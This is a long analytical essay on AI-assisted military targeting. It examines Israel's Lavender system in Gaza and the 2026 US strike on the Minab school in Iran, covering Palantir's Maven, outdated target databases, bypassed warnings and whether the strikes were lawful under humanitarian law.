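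Wolf thinks Lavender probably played no part in these legal decisions, but the decisions could still have affected its results. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included data on civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. Software trained on those examples would flag people who communicate like civil defence workers. If the staff who tested it used the same loose definition, they would count a civil defence worker as a correct result. The 90% figure measured affiliation with Hamas, and some of the people affiliated with it may have been civilians.

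### Whether this person fits

A person is a lawful target because he belongs to the armed group or because of what he does in the fighting. Lavender's data seldom showed either directly, so it used what Wolf calls proxy features, signs that tend to accompany membership. A uniform is usually a very good proxy, but Hamas fighters often wear none, so the software had to combine many weak signs.

Some of those signs probably weakened once the war started. On 13 October 2023, the IDF told 1.1 million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes, and by late November about 1.7 million people in the territory were displaced. Moving house may once have distinguished some militants from their neighbours, but by then most of the population had moved. People also lost, shared and replaced their phones. Unless the developers kept adjusting for this, Lavender may have become less accurate just as the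 army began to rely on it.

Lavender's threshold involves the same trade-off as a drone's recognition software. In one of Wolf's examples, people who show every sign on a list are targets 99% of the time, but only half of all targets show every sign, so an army that requires a full match misses the other half. Wolf argues that commanders must at least measure the error rate, because the law lets them weigh the lives a precaution would save against the military disadvantage it would cause. Halving an error rate of 10% would take 1,850 of the 37,000 people off the list, while halving a rate of 1% would take off 185.

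Checking that the target is a man adds separate evidence, but it catches only women marked by mistake and lets every civilian man through. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 marked people are civilians, and 20 of those civilians are women. The check removes the 20 women and leaves 80 civilians among 980 targets, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 8%.

Better checks were available. Some officers listened for a suspect to discuss his role in the military wing, which is direct evidence of membership. An intelligence officer who defended the reliance on Lavender told +972 Magazine that in war there was no time to do this for every junior fighter. Analysts may have lacked the time, but the army had decided how many people to target, and a man at home at night usually poses less urgent danger than one firing a rocket. Even if a further check is not feasible, people must still be presumed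 to be civilians in cases of doubt, so the commander may have to leave the person alone.

### Whether this is the right person and place

Soldiers who meet an enemy in uniform can usually classify and locate him at the same moment. After Lavender marked a person, the army still had to find him, perhaps days later, and often did so through his phone.

B. said the most common mistake happened when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", whom the army then bombed at home with his family. Human Rights Watch considers phone location too inaccurate to establish that a particular person is in a particular place. These mistakes can add to the 10%, since checking whether the named person belongs to Hamas does not show who is carrying his phone. If 90% of names were right, and the army found the right person in 90% of those cases, only 81 strikes in 100 would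 be aimed at the intended militant.

The IDF sometimes had better means of identifying people. A soldier told The Washington Post that it obtained live photographs of people inside their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members. The matches appeared accurate, but a correct identification does not make someone a lawful target, and some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that the people were still active members.

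A strike in mid-November 2023 combined doubt about whether the target was lawful at all with old information about his location. According to Kingsley, the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two women. No public evidence links Lavender or Where's Daddy? to this strike.

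Attacking a target at home raises a further problem because his family is most likely to be with him there. Article 57 requires attackers to choose methods that limit civilian harm when feasible, even if the harm would not be excessive. Attacking him when he was alone outside might have spared everyone else, though he would have been harder to find. Three sources told +972 Magazine that the army used only unguided bombs against junior targets marked by Lavender, to save expensive ones. The IDF replied that it chose munitions on operational and humanitarian grounds, that most were precision-guided, and that aircraft computers made the unguided ones accurate.

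### Casualty limits set in advance

Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the IDF authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Its procedures had four levels, which allowed no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten and up to 20. The highest level became standard that day. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit rarely reached ten.

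+972 Magazine's sources said the limit was 15 or 20 civilians killed for each junior militant. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. Officers told both outlets that the military sometimes approved strikes on senior commanders that were expected to kill more than 100 civilians. A source said the army authorised the killing of about 300 civilians in an attack on the Hamas brigade commander Ayman Nofal.

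The IDF began to tighten the rules on 5 November, when it started requiring officers to get special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in attacks on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. By late January 2024, officers needed special permission for nearly all strikes that would endanger more than ten civilians, except those on the most senior commanders.

Such limits need not be unlawful. An army can use them to decide who must approve a dangerous strike, though a strike below the limit may still be disproportionate. The United States used similar limits against Islamic State. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander of that campaign, said that the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed approval from the head of Central Command.

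Officers have to judge proportionality separately for each attack. Suppose two junior fighters are each at home with 18 civilians. One leads an anti-tank team that will face advancing troops in the morning, and the other used to guard a depot that no longer exists. An officer could approve both strikes under a limit of 20 civilian deaths, though killing the former guard would bring almost no military advantage. The strike on the team leader might also be excessive.

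The evidence for the limits is therefore stronger than the evidence for how officers applied them. Kingsley verified the orders with officers familiar with them, and the IDF acknowledged changing its rules of engagement. But a limit in itself broke the law only if officers treated the number as a substitute for judgement. Officers told +972 Magazine that they did so, without examining individual cases, and one said that "the principle of proportionality did not exist". The IDF says its procedures require each strike to be assessed separately "and not categorically".

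Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar, argued in 2024 that Israel's AI-enabled targeting jeopardised the moral and legal standards of warfare. Wolf cites her among the critics who focus on how much time and knowledge the person approving a target has, and whether that person trusts the software too readily (automation bias). Dorsey and Marta Bo also argue that much of the legal judgement comes before final approval, a point that applies strongly to preset limits. If the software has supplied the name and an order has set the acceptable number of deaths, the officer has little left to judge, even with more than 20 seconds to do it.

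Errors in identifying or locating targets also raise the number of civilians killed for each fighter. Suppose that officers order 100 strikes on junior fighters, each expected to kill 15 other people. With perfect information, the strikes would kill 100 fighters and 1,500 civilians. If one target in ten is not a fighter and one in five is not at home, they kill 72 fighters (100 × 0.9 × 0.8) and about 1,508 civilians, including eight people wrongly marked as fighters. The ratio rises from 15 civilians per fighter to about 21, although every file still lists 15. A commander who knows these error rates should take them into account.

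The estimate of civilians present could be wrong too. The IDF divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents remained in each. Officers then typically assumed that the same share remained in any particular building. If a quarter of a sector's residents remained, officers would count four people in a house where 16 had lived before the war.

On 16 November 2023, the IDF hit the Malaka family's house while trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived there before the war, but relatives had moved in and 52 were inside. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. Because the neighbourhood had largely emptied, Kingsley concludes that the formula would have suggested only a handful of people were in the house. A limit of 20, or even five, gives no protection if the estimate is that far below the true number. A soldier told The Washington Post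 that a similar calculation ignored phones that were switched off and children without phones. From November, American special operations officers repeatedly warned the IDF about the model.

A limit on each strike also does not limit the total number of civilians killed. A thousand strikes, each expected to kill 15 civilians, could all stay within the limit and together kill 15,000. On 8 October, the IDF ordered that strikes should endanger no more than 500 civilians a day in total, but it removed that limit two days later. The proportionality rule applies to each attack separately, so removing the daily limit was not in itself a breach.

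### Databases for analysts, or a list to approve

The IDF's defence is strongest when it describes its rules. An analyst must independently examine any suggestion from Gospel or Lavender, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. A commander who did not identify the target then decides whether to strike. The IDF says that the tools only organise intelligence people could already access, and that they make mistakes less likely. Used this way, Lavender could protect a civilian by helping an analyst notice that two records conflict.

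In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) tried to reconcile the opposing accounts. This is easier if the IDF is describing its written rules and the officers are describing what happened in their units. A rule requiring independent verification could have existed while some units ignored it under pressure. Kingsley's evidence fits this explanation best, because at least eight officers said that the amount of verification varied. The explanation would not fit +972 Magazine's stronger claim that the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists. If that claim is right, senior officers authorised the practice, but if units acted on their own, supervision and discipline failed. Either way, attacks made without feasible checks would breach the duty to verify, whatever the written rules required.

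The commander's separate decision was also a weaker safeguard than it appears. A former senior official told The Washington Post that reports to senior leaders presented all findings the same way, whether they came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander who did not know that a name came from Lavender could not ask about its score or allow for a 10% error rate. An analyst could open the underlying information, but it did not go up the chain of command with the recommendation.

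Nobody has published the error rate of human analysts working on the same junior targets without Lavender, the comparison that would best test the claim of greater accuracy. Human analysts might have done worse. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. However, an internal audit found that one of the IDF's language tools was less accurate than a human officer, and some Arabic-processing software could not process slang. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but accepts that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the systems.

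In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds that Lavender itself violates humanitarian law. That finding is easier to defend for the reported practice than for the software alone, because a ranked list could serve as a starting point for lawful investigation. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. A file with a name, an address and an estimate of civilian deaths suggests that someone assessed the target individually, even if nobody did.

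Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi* (2026), a Turkish summary of Ben Daniel's investigation, reports that some of the pressure for more targets came from Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Two days into the war, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet that the IDF had struck 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When Halevi replied that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly said he did not care about targets and told him to bomb whatever he could. Officers had already described similar pressure lower down the chain of command, and five told Kingsley that superiors encouraged many of them to propose a certain number of targets each day.

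People decided to attack junior fighters at home and to accept up to 20 civilian deaths, and the order of 7 October came about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. Lavender's automatic use therefore cannot explain the bombing of those first two weeks, though Gospel was already available. The software let the army find more targets once its stock of researched ones ran low. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force had used up much of that stock within days. Without the software, the IDF would have had to slow down, spend far more analysts' time on each new name, or bomb with even less information.

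## The Minab school strike: how an old record became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building was an old target, unlike the new ones Israeli officers used software to find in Gaza, and American records still listed it as part of a naval base.

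The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike. President Trump first blamed Iran, without offering evidence, and said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so most evidence about the American side comes from officials who spoke anonymously to news organisations.

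### The Maven Smart System in the Iran war

The software that special operators tried in Somalia in 2017 drew marks on drone video. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, puts such marks on a map with satellite images, radar signals, intercepted messages and documents. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command's version used 179 data sources in 2024 and that the command has added many more since. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) says Maven probably also uses the databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the military intelligence service that helps develop targets.

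An officer can select a marked object, compare the weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, estimated that analysts had spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had relied on more than 2,000 staff.

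Before the attack on Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. It also helped assess the damage after each strike.

CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's count for the first 38 days as more than 13,000, or about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total. Both figures count targets struck, whether or not Maven discovered them. American planners had kept target lists for a possible war with Iran for decades, and two people familiar with the planning told The Washington Post that many of the locations came from Israeli intelligence.

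Officially, people still make all the usual decisions when they use the software. As Defense One describes the process, a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets along with a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. Other specialists match weapons to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He also said AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days.

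### What Claude did inside Maven

Since late 2024, Maven has also included Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. A large language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions, summarise documents and write. Accounts of what Claude did in the Iran war differ widely.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives Claude the largest role, reporting that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Klare describes a combined system that commanders can use to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them. Other accounts give Claude a smaller role. The New York Times reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran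 school strike*, says it scans and summarises documents. Defense One considers it an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together, since Maven could already combine data and assess damage before Claude was added. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran, but not to draw up target lists.

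The Decoder's figure may well be a mix-up, because it matches the number of targets that US forces struck that day with help from the whole Maven system. The other accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "suggesting a target" may mean different things in each. Suppose an officer types a request for every radar within 50 kilometres of a port. Claude turns the request into a database search and returns a ranked list. The officer might say that Claude produced a target list, while an engineer might say that it only fetched records that people had entered years before. Either way, the officer's list would contain any mistakes in those records.

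The companies and the Pentagon have done little to clear this up. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to The Washington Post, and the Pentagon would not confirm or deny to Futurism that AI had a role in the school strike. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Both therefore had reasons to care how the public saw Claude's part in the war.

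No public evidence shows that Claude handled the school's record. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target. That is probably right, because the building was in American records long before the military had any language model. Claude could still have summarised or ranked the record before the strike.

### How the school stayed in the records as a base

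The building was originally part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence separating the building from the base went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. Over time, watchtowers disappeared, a sports field appeared on the asphalt and someone painted the walls blue and pink.

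There was evidence online as well as in satellite images. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found the school's website, and Albergotti notes that the school also appeared in Iranian business listings. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that it was one of more than 30 schools of the same name that served families with close ties to the Guards or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the base and others were local children from Minab, but all were civilians regardless of their parents' jobs.

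The DIA's main target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Each site has a reference number and an agency responsible for keeping its record up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for this site. The DIA had also long paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy. MIDB's more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and government auditors pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

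One analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. A US official separately told Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but that the people developing targets did not know. Bloomberg's September investigation also describes the 2019 discovery and the unconnected system, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). This is one of the best-supported parts of the story, although the three news organisations may have shared sources.

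The Decoder adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and that their imagery was seven years old, which would date it to around 2019. The change to a school was already visible in a 2018 image, which Bloomberg describes as showing brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. The reviewers may therefore have had a picture of a school and not recognised it, so the age of the imagery may not explain the error. Albergotti's explanation is that without an older photograph for comparison, someone who believed the area was a base would have had little reason to doubt it.

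### From the target list to the missiles

The compound was probably on an American target list long before the war. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if it had not been. The military also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and a person familiar with the planning did not know whether the school was among them.

Analysts then tried to update thousands of records. According to a CNN report of 7 July, relayed in Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), they began with moving targets that US forces expected to strike early and with sites that posed an immediate threat to American troops. They gave fixed sites a lower priority and did not update the record, more than ten years old, for the base beside the school. This order makes some sense, since a missile launcher can move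 overnight, but a building's use can also change, and confirming its coordinates will not reveal that.

Bloomberg's sources said Maven included the site among its recommendations for the first day of the war, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The New York Times reported that officers at Central Command created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data. The data included a code that labelled the school itself as a military target.

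Early reports disagreed about what planners thought the building was. One person told The Washington Post that planners had identified it as a factory and approved it for attack, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Unlike an old naval base label, which would once have been correct, a factory label might always have been wrong, and would point to a mistake in the original analysis as well as a failure to update it. Later reports have mostly supported the explanation that the military mistook the school for part of the base.

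Several checks should have taken place after the target was listed and before the strike. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers normally look over targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. A formal but optional procedure called target vetting also tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has established whether Central Command used it here.

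Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, Bloomberg reported. Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff who did this work. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Across the Pentagon, the number of these specialists fell by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter account of Bloomberg's findings by a critic of the administration.

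The cuts also stopped the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office created at Congress's direction, from updating no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that people in the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date. Restoring the staff might therefore not have saved the school. Ten specialists dividing the first day's 1,000 targets would have had 100 each, but they could have worked on the fixed sites during the months of planning. A base with other buildings just outside its wall is an obvious place to look for civilians.

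28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and staff at the school started telephoning parents to collect their children. State media announced the closure of all schools at 10:15. The provincial governor said the missiles hit the school at around 10:45. But Abdollah Karyanipak, who had two sons there, told The Washington Post that he arrived at around 11:20 and was waiting at the entrance when the first explosion threw him backwards. Two more followed within about ten seconds. Both boys, aged seven and eight, were killed.

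The number of missiles is also uncertain. A UN fact-finding mission counted two, Just Security describes three strikes, and Associated Press could not verify a number. The New York Times's analysis indicates that a precision strike hit the building around the same time that other strikes hit the base. Together with the coordinates and the military label, this suggests that the missiles went where planners had sent them.

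### How many people died

Iranian officials, UN investigators and Airwars have given different death tolls:

| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, cited in March | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported it | 182 (168 children and 14 teachers) | 168 |
| Iranian state media, as Associated Press reported it | 168 | Not given |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
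| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |

The figure of 168 may explain much of the confusion. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives it as the number of children killed and adds 14 teachers, while Associated Press gives it as the total death toll. If Associated Press is right, adding the teachers counts some people twice. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died.

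Airwars spent months checking identities and named 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults. The adults included 26 staff and five parents who each lost at least one child. The list sets a firm minimum for the death toll, but it may omit people whose families have not spoken publicly or whose remains nobody could identify. The UN mission, which found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, reported the same totals. It may have used some of the same evidence, so the match is not necessarily independent confirmation.

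### Old data, bypassed warnings and trust in Maven

The first explanations focused on the old record. Officials told The New York Times in March that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the error. They thought it probably came from a common human failing in war rather than from new technology. Important questions remained, including why nobody had double-checked the data.

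A week later, Albergotti reported for Semafor that humans were to blame, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the satellite images or even an internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true of AI in general, but the military was already using Maven, and no report indicates that Maven flagged the problem. Software that could find a school's website helps protect the school only if somebody has set it to search and made someone responsible for acting on the result.

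CNN's July report made the human failure look more serious than the March account, under which it was possible that nobody involved had realised the record was so old. According to *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026), three sources told CNN that messages had warned senior officials that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". A target could go on a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. Two of the sources said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the lists. On CNN's account, people with the power to stop the strike had been told to have the intelligence checked again, though they had not been told that the building was a school.

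On 19 September, Bloomberg reported a longer chain of failures, with officials involved in the internal review saying that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Some personnel at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about possible targets. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes too far, because the officials criticised people's reliance on Maven as one cause among several. Bloomberg's sources were probably better informed than officials who spoke within two weeks of the strike, but they may also have been protecting colleagues by placing some of the blame on software rather than on a commander.

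Cohen's later CNN story, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives some support to the idea of a longer chain. It cites a US official who said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

The CNN and Bloomberg accounts can both be true if the warnings about old data appeared in the databases but not in Maven. That would explain why people were still waiting for Maven to produce warnings when the system was already producing them. Cohen places the warnings in "critical databases", and Harici reports that both the MIDB and MARS indicated that the information needed updating. In that case, an officer who worked only in Maven could have seen a target with no warning and taken that as reassurance.

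The reports may also describe different people and different checks. CNN's sources blamed senior commanders who approved lists, while Bloomberg's described other personnel at Central Command. A warning about age needs only the date of the last review, whereas noticing that a supposed naval building has a playground requires comparing the record with a picture. Staff could have known that a record was old and still expected Maven to flag any errors in it.

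The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) places the alerts inside the Pentagon's "target-development platform". If that platform was Maven, its users should have seen the alerts, and it would be much harder to explain why they relied on Maven to find old data. CNN's own wording makes it more likely that the alerts were in the databases.

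Warnings of this kind can also become less useful when there are too many. Suppose 700 of 1,000 records carry the same notice that they need review. Every notice is correct, but none distinguishes a radar on an empty hillside from a base next to a school, and commanders in a hurry might dismiss all 700 together. A more useful warning would also show how close the target was to homes, schools or clinics, so that analysts could start with the records where a mistake would kill the most people.

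Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim is consistent with every account of the strike, since the DIA supplied the data and Central Command was supposed to check it. But some of Maven's users were relying on it for a check that its maker did not think it was responsible for providing. After the strike, according to Erfan, Palantir added functions to re-examine intelligence and flag errors that human reviewers had missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it does not prove that the earlier version was defective.

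### What would probably have gone wrong without Maven

Many of the failures at Minab began before Maven recommended anything:

| What went wrong | Would it probably have happened without Maven? |
|---|---|
| Nobody changed the military label after the school separated from the base | Yes |
| The analyst's 2019 note did not reach the target database | Yes |
| No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site | Yes, because of the staff cuts |
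| Analysts did not update the record before the war | Perhaps, though a shorter target list would have left more time |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Perhaps, though a slower campaign might have reduced the pressure |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old data | No, but they might have trusted the database instead |

The recommendation may have made little difference. The blog post *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* argues that planners had probably put the compound into a contingency plan, with an aim point on the building that became the school, while that building was still military. The author has no inside knowledge of the file, but the argument fits what former officials say about the old lists. The Guards' navy was also a top priority for the campaign, so human planners could easily have chosen the same base.

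Maven's ranking might have mattered more for the timing. Iran ordered its schools to close about half an hour before the time the governor gave for the strike, and parents were already arriving. If the site had been lower on the list and the missiles had come that evening, they would probably have hit an almost empty building. But Minab is only about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, and officers worried about Iranian attacks on shipping might have put a naval base there near the top without Maven.

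If AI contributed to the strike, it most likely did so by speeding up targeting. EconoTimes reports Bloomberg's finding that Maven cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. CSIS argues that such software can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, while Defense One takes Minab as a sign that targeting now moves faster than people can validate it. They disagree partly about which work the software speeds up. Suppose a headquarters has 2,000 hours of analysts' time for checking targets. With 100 targets, it can spend 20 hours on each. If software lets it prepare 1,000 targets, it has only two hours for each unless checking also becomes faster.

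Even so, two hours would have been more than enough to check the Minab site. A satellite image from December 2025 showed dozens of children playing in the schoolyard. If a first look at a recent image took ten minutes, 1,000 targets would need about 167 hours, or 17 analysts for one ten-hour day. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the agency responsible for satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with the regional commands. A full review takes much longer than a first look, and the analysts had thousands of records to update, but lack of time still does not seem to be a complete excuse. Commanders could have required a quick look at every fixed site before attacking it, or postponed attacks on the sites that nobody had looked at.

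A shortage of specialists made this harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He had earlier told The Washington Post that getting current and accurate data into the software had been the biggest challenge since Maven began.

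Misplaced trust does not require AI either. Before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, but the CIA had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with other American errors, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. Maven may have given people a better reason to feel confident about a target, because one that appears in a system with well over 100 data sources looks as though those sources have been compared, even if the only evidence for it is one line in an old database.

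The same technology might have caught the mistake. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. That check seems sensible for a school with its own website, but an analyst had already found the mismatch in 2019 without such software. If the software had stored its finding in the same unconnected tool, the officers preparing the strike would still not have seen it.

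## Was the Minab strike unlawful?

The fullest official answer so far is a September 2026 report (A/HRC/63/61) by the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Islamic Republic of Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters. The mission accuses the United States of war crimes in two strikes on 28 February, one on the school in Minab and the other on a sports complex and homes in the town of Lamerd. It also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity.

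### What the UN mission found

The mission concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact", and ruled out a stray missile or collateral damage. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) describes the physical evidence. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base. Two missiles hit the school a short time apart. The first hit the lower floor. Children then moved upstairs, and the second hit the floor they had moved to. Weapons specialists identified the weapon as an American Tomahawk missile.

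This finding about where the missiles were aimed rules out a guidance failure, but the planners could have aimed at the building because they believed it belonged to the navy.

The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that the whole report drew on interviews with 73 witnesses, as well as satellite images, videos, experts and 75 documents from Iran's government. In her speech, in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), she also acknowledged that investigators had no access to the country and that the findings capture only part of what happened. Such evidence can establish what hit the school, but it is much less useful for showing what American officers knew.

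The mission wrote to the United States three times and got no reply (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Admiral Cooper had acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. When the inquiry's preliminary findings leaked in March, the White House said only that the investigation was continuing (Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*).

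The mission's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe". Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) use the same phrase when they decide whether to issue an arrest warrant, but a conviction requires much stronger proof. The mission cannot bring criminal cases itself, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

### Different crimes at Minab and Lamerd

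The mission named the crime at Minab as "launching an indiscriminate attack" that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian property. The mission's paragraph on this appears in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). In its own report on the war, Iran's Foreign Ministry instead accuses the United States of "directing attacks against" the school.

In March 2026, the mission applied a label like Iran's to Israel's 2025 bombing of Tehran's Evin prison. It found reasonable grounds to believe that Israel had committed the crime of "intentionally directing attacks against a civilian object", Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The mission chose a different crime for Minab, which suggests that it did not think the evidence showed that American officers knew they were attacking a school.

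At Lamerd, an American Precision Strike Missile scattered tungsten pellets over the sports complex and nearby homes, killing at least 22 people. YAC News reports that the mission also called this an indiscriminate attack. The lawyer Gabor Rona says the mission found the attack disproportionate because of the choice of a weapon that spreads fragments over a wide area (Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*). The two descriptions are compatible because Additional Protocol I lists disproportionate attacks as one kind of indiscriminate attack.

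The remedies would differ, however. Correcting the target database could have saved the school. At Lamerd, planners would have needed to choose a weapon that affected a smaller area, or call off the strike.

### How a precise strike can be indiscriminate

The Protocol's definition of an indiscriminate attack includes any attack "not directed at a specific military objective". The school was not a military objective, so on a literal reading the strike was indiscriminate, even though the missiles apparently hit the building they were aimed at. This differs from the usual example of an indiscriminate attack, a barrage of rockets fired into a town.

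That reading is too broad on its own. It would also cover a patrol that watched a house for two days, made every feasible check and still hit a family. The mission's finding is narrower. As Rona summarises it, the Minab attack was indiscriminate because the attacker recklessly failed to verify the target. This makes some sense, since an attacker who does not bother to find out what a building is can hardly be said to have directed the attack at a military objective.

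Rona finds the mission's case against Iran's government convincing, but thinks the mission could have said more to make its case against the United States convincing. A writer at Opinio Juris is harsher and calls the war-crimes analysis unconvincing, but has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict.

The United States and Iran never ratified the Protocol, so the finding depends heavily on whether customary law treats recklessness as enough for this crime. It also depends heavily on whether somebody involved in the strike was reckless, which is hard to show without American documents or testimony.

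### A state's breach and a person's crime

A state is responsible for what its forces do and owes compensation for their violations of the law of war, even if no one committed a crime. Individuals commit war crimes, and a prosecutor has to prove what the accused knew or intended. An honest mistake may therefore protect an officer from prosecution without clearing the state. The mission's statement that "the United States committed the war crime" confuses the state's responsibility with an individual's guilt.

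There is a strong case that the United States breached its duty to verify. Joseph Orenstein, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), argues that an attacker violates Article 57 if it fails to keep its intelligence on a fixed site current before approving a strike, at least where it can observe the site. On this view, commanders breached the duty when they approved the target without an adequate check, and would have done so even if the school had been empty.

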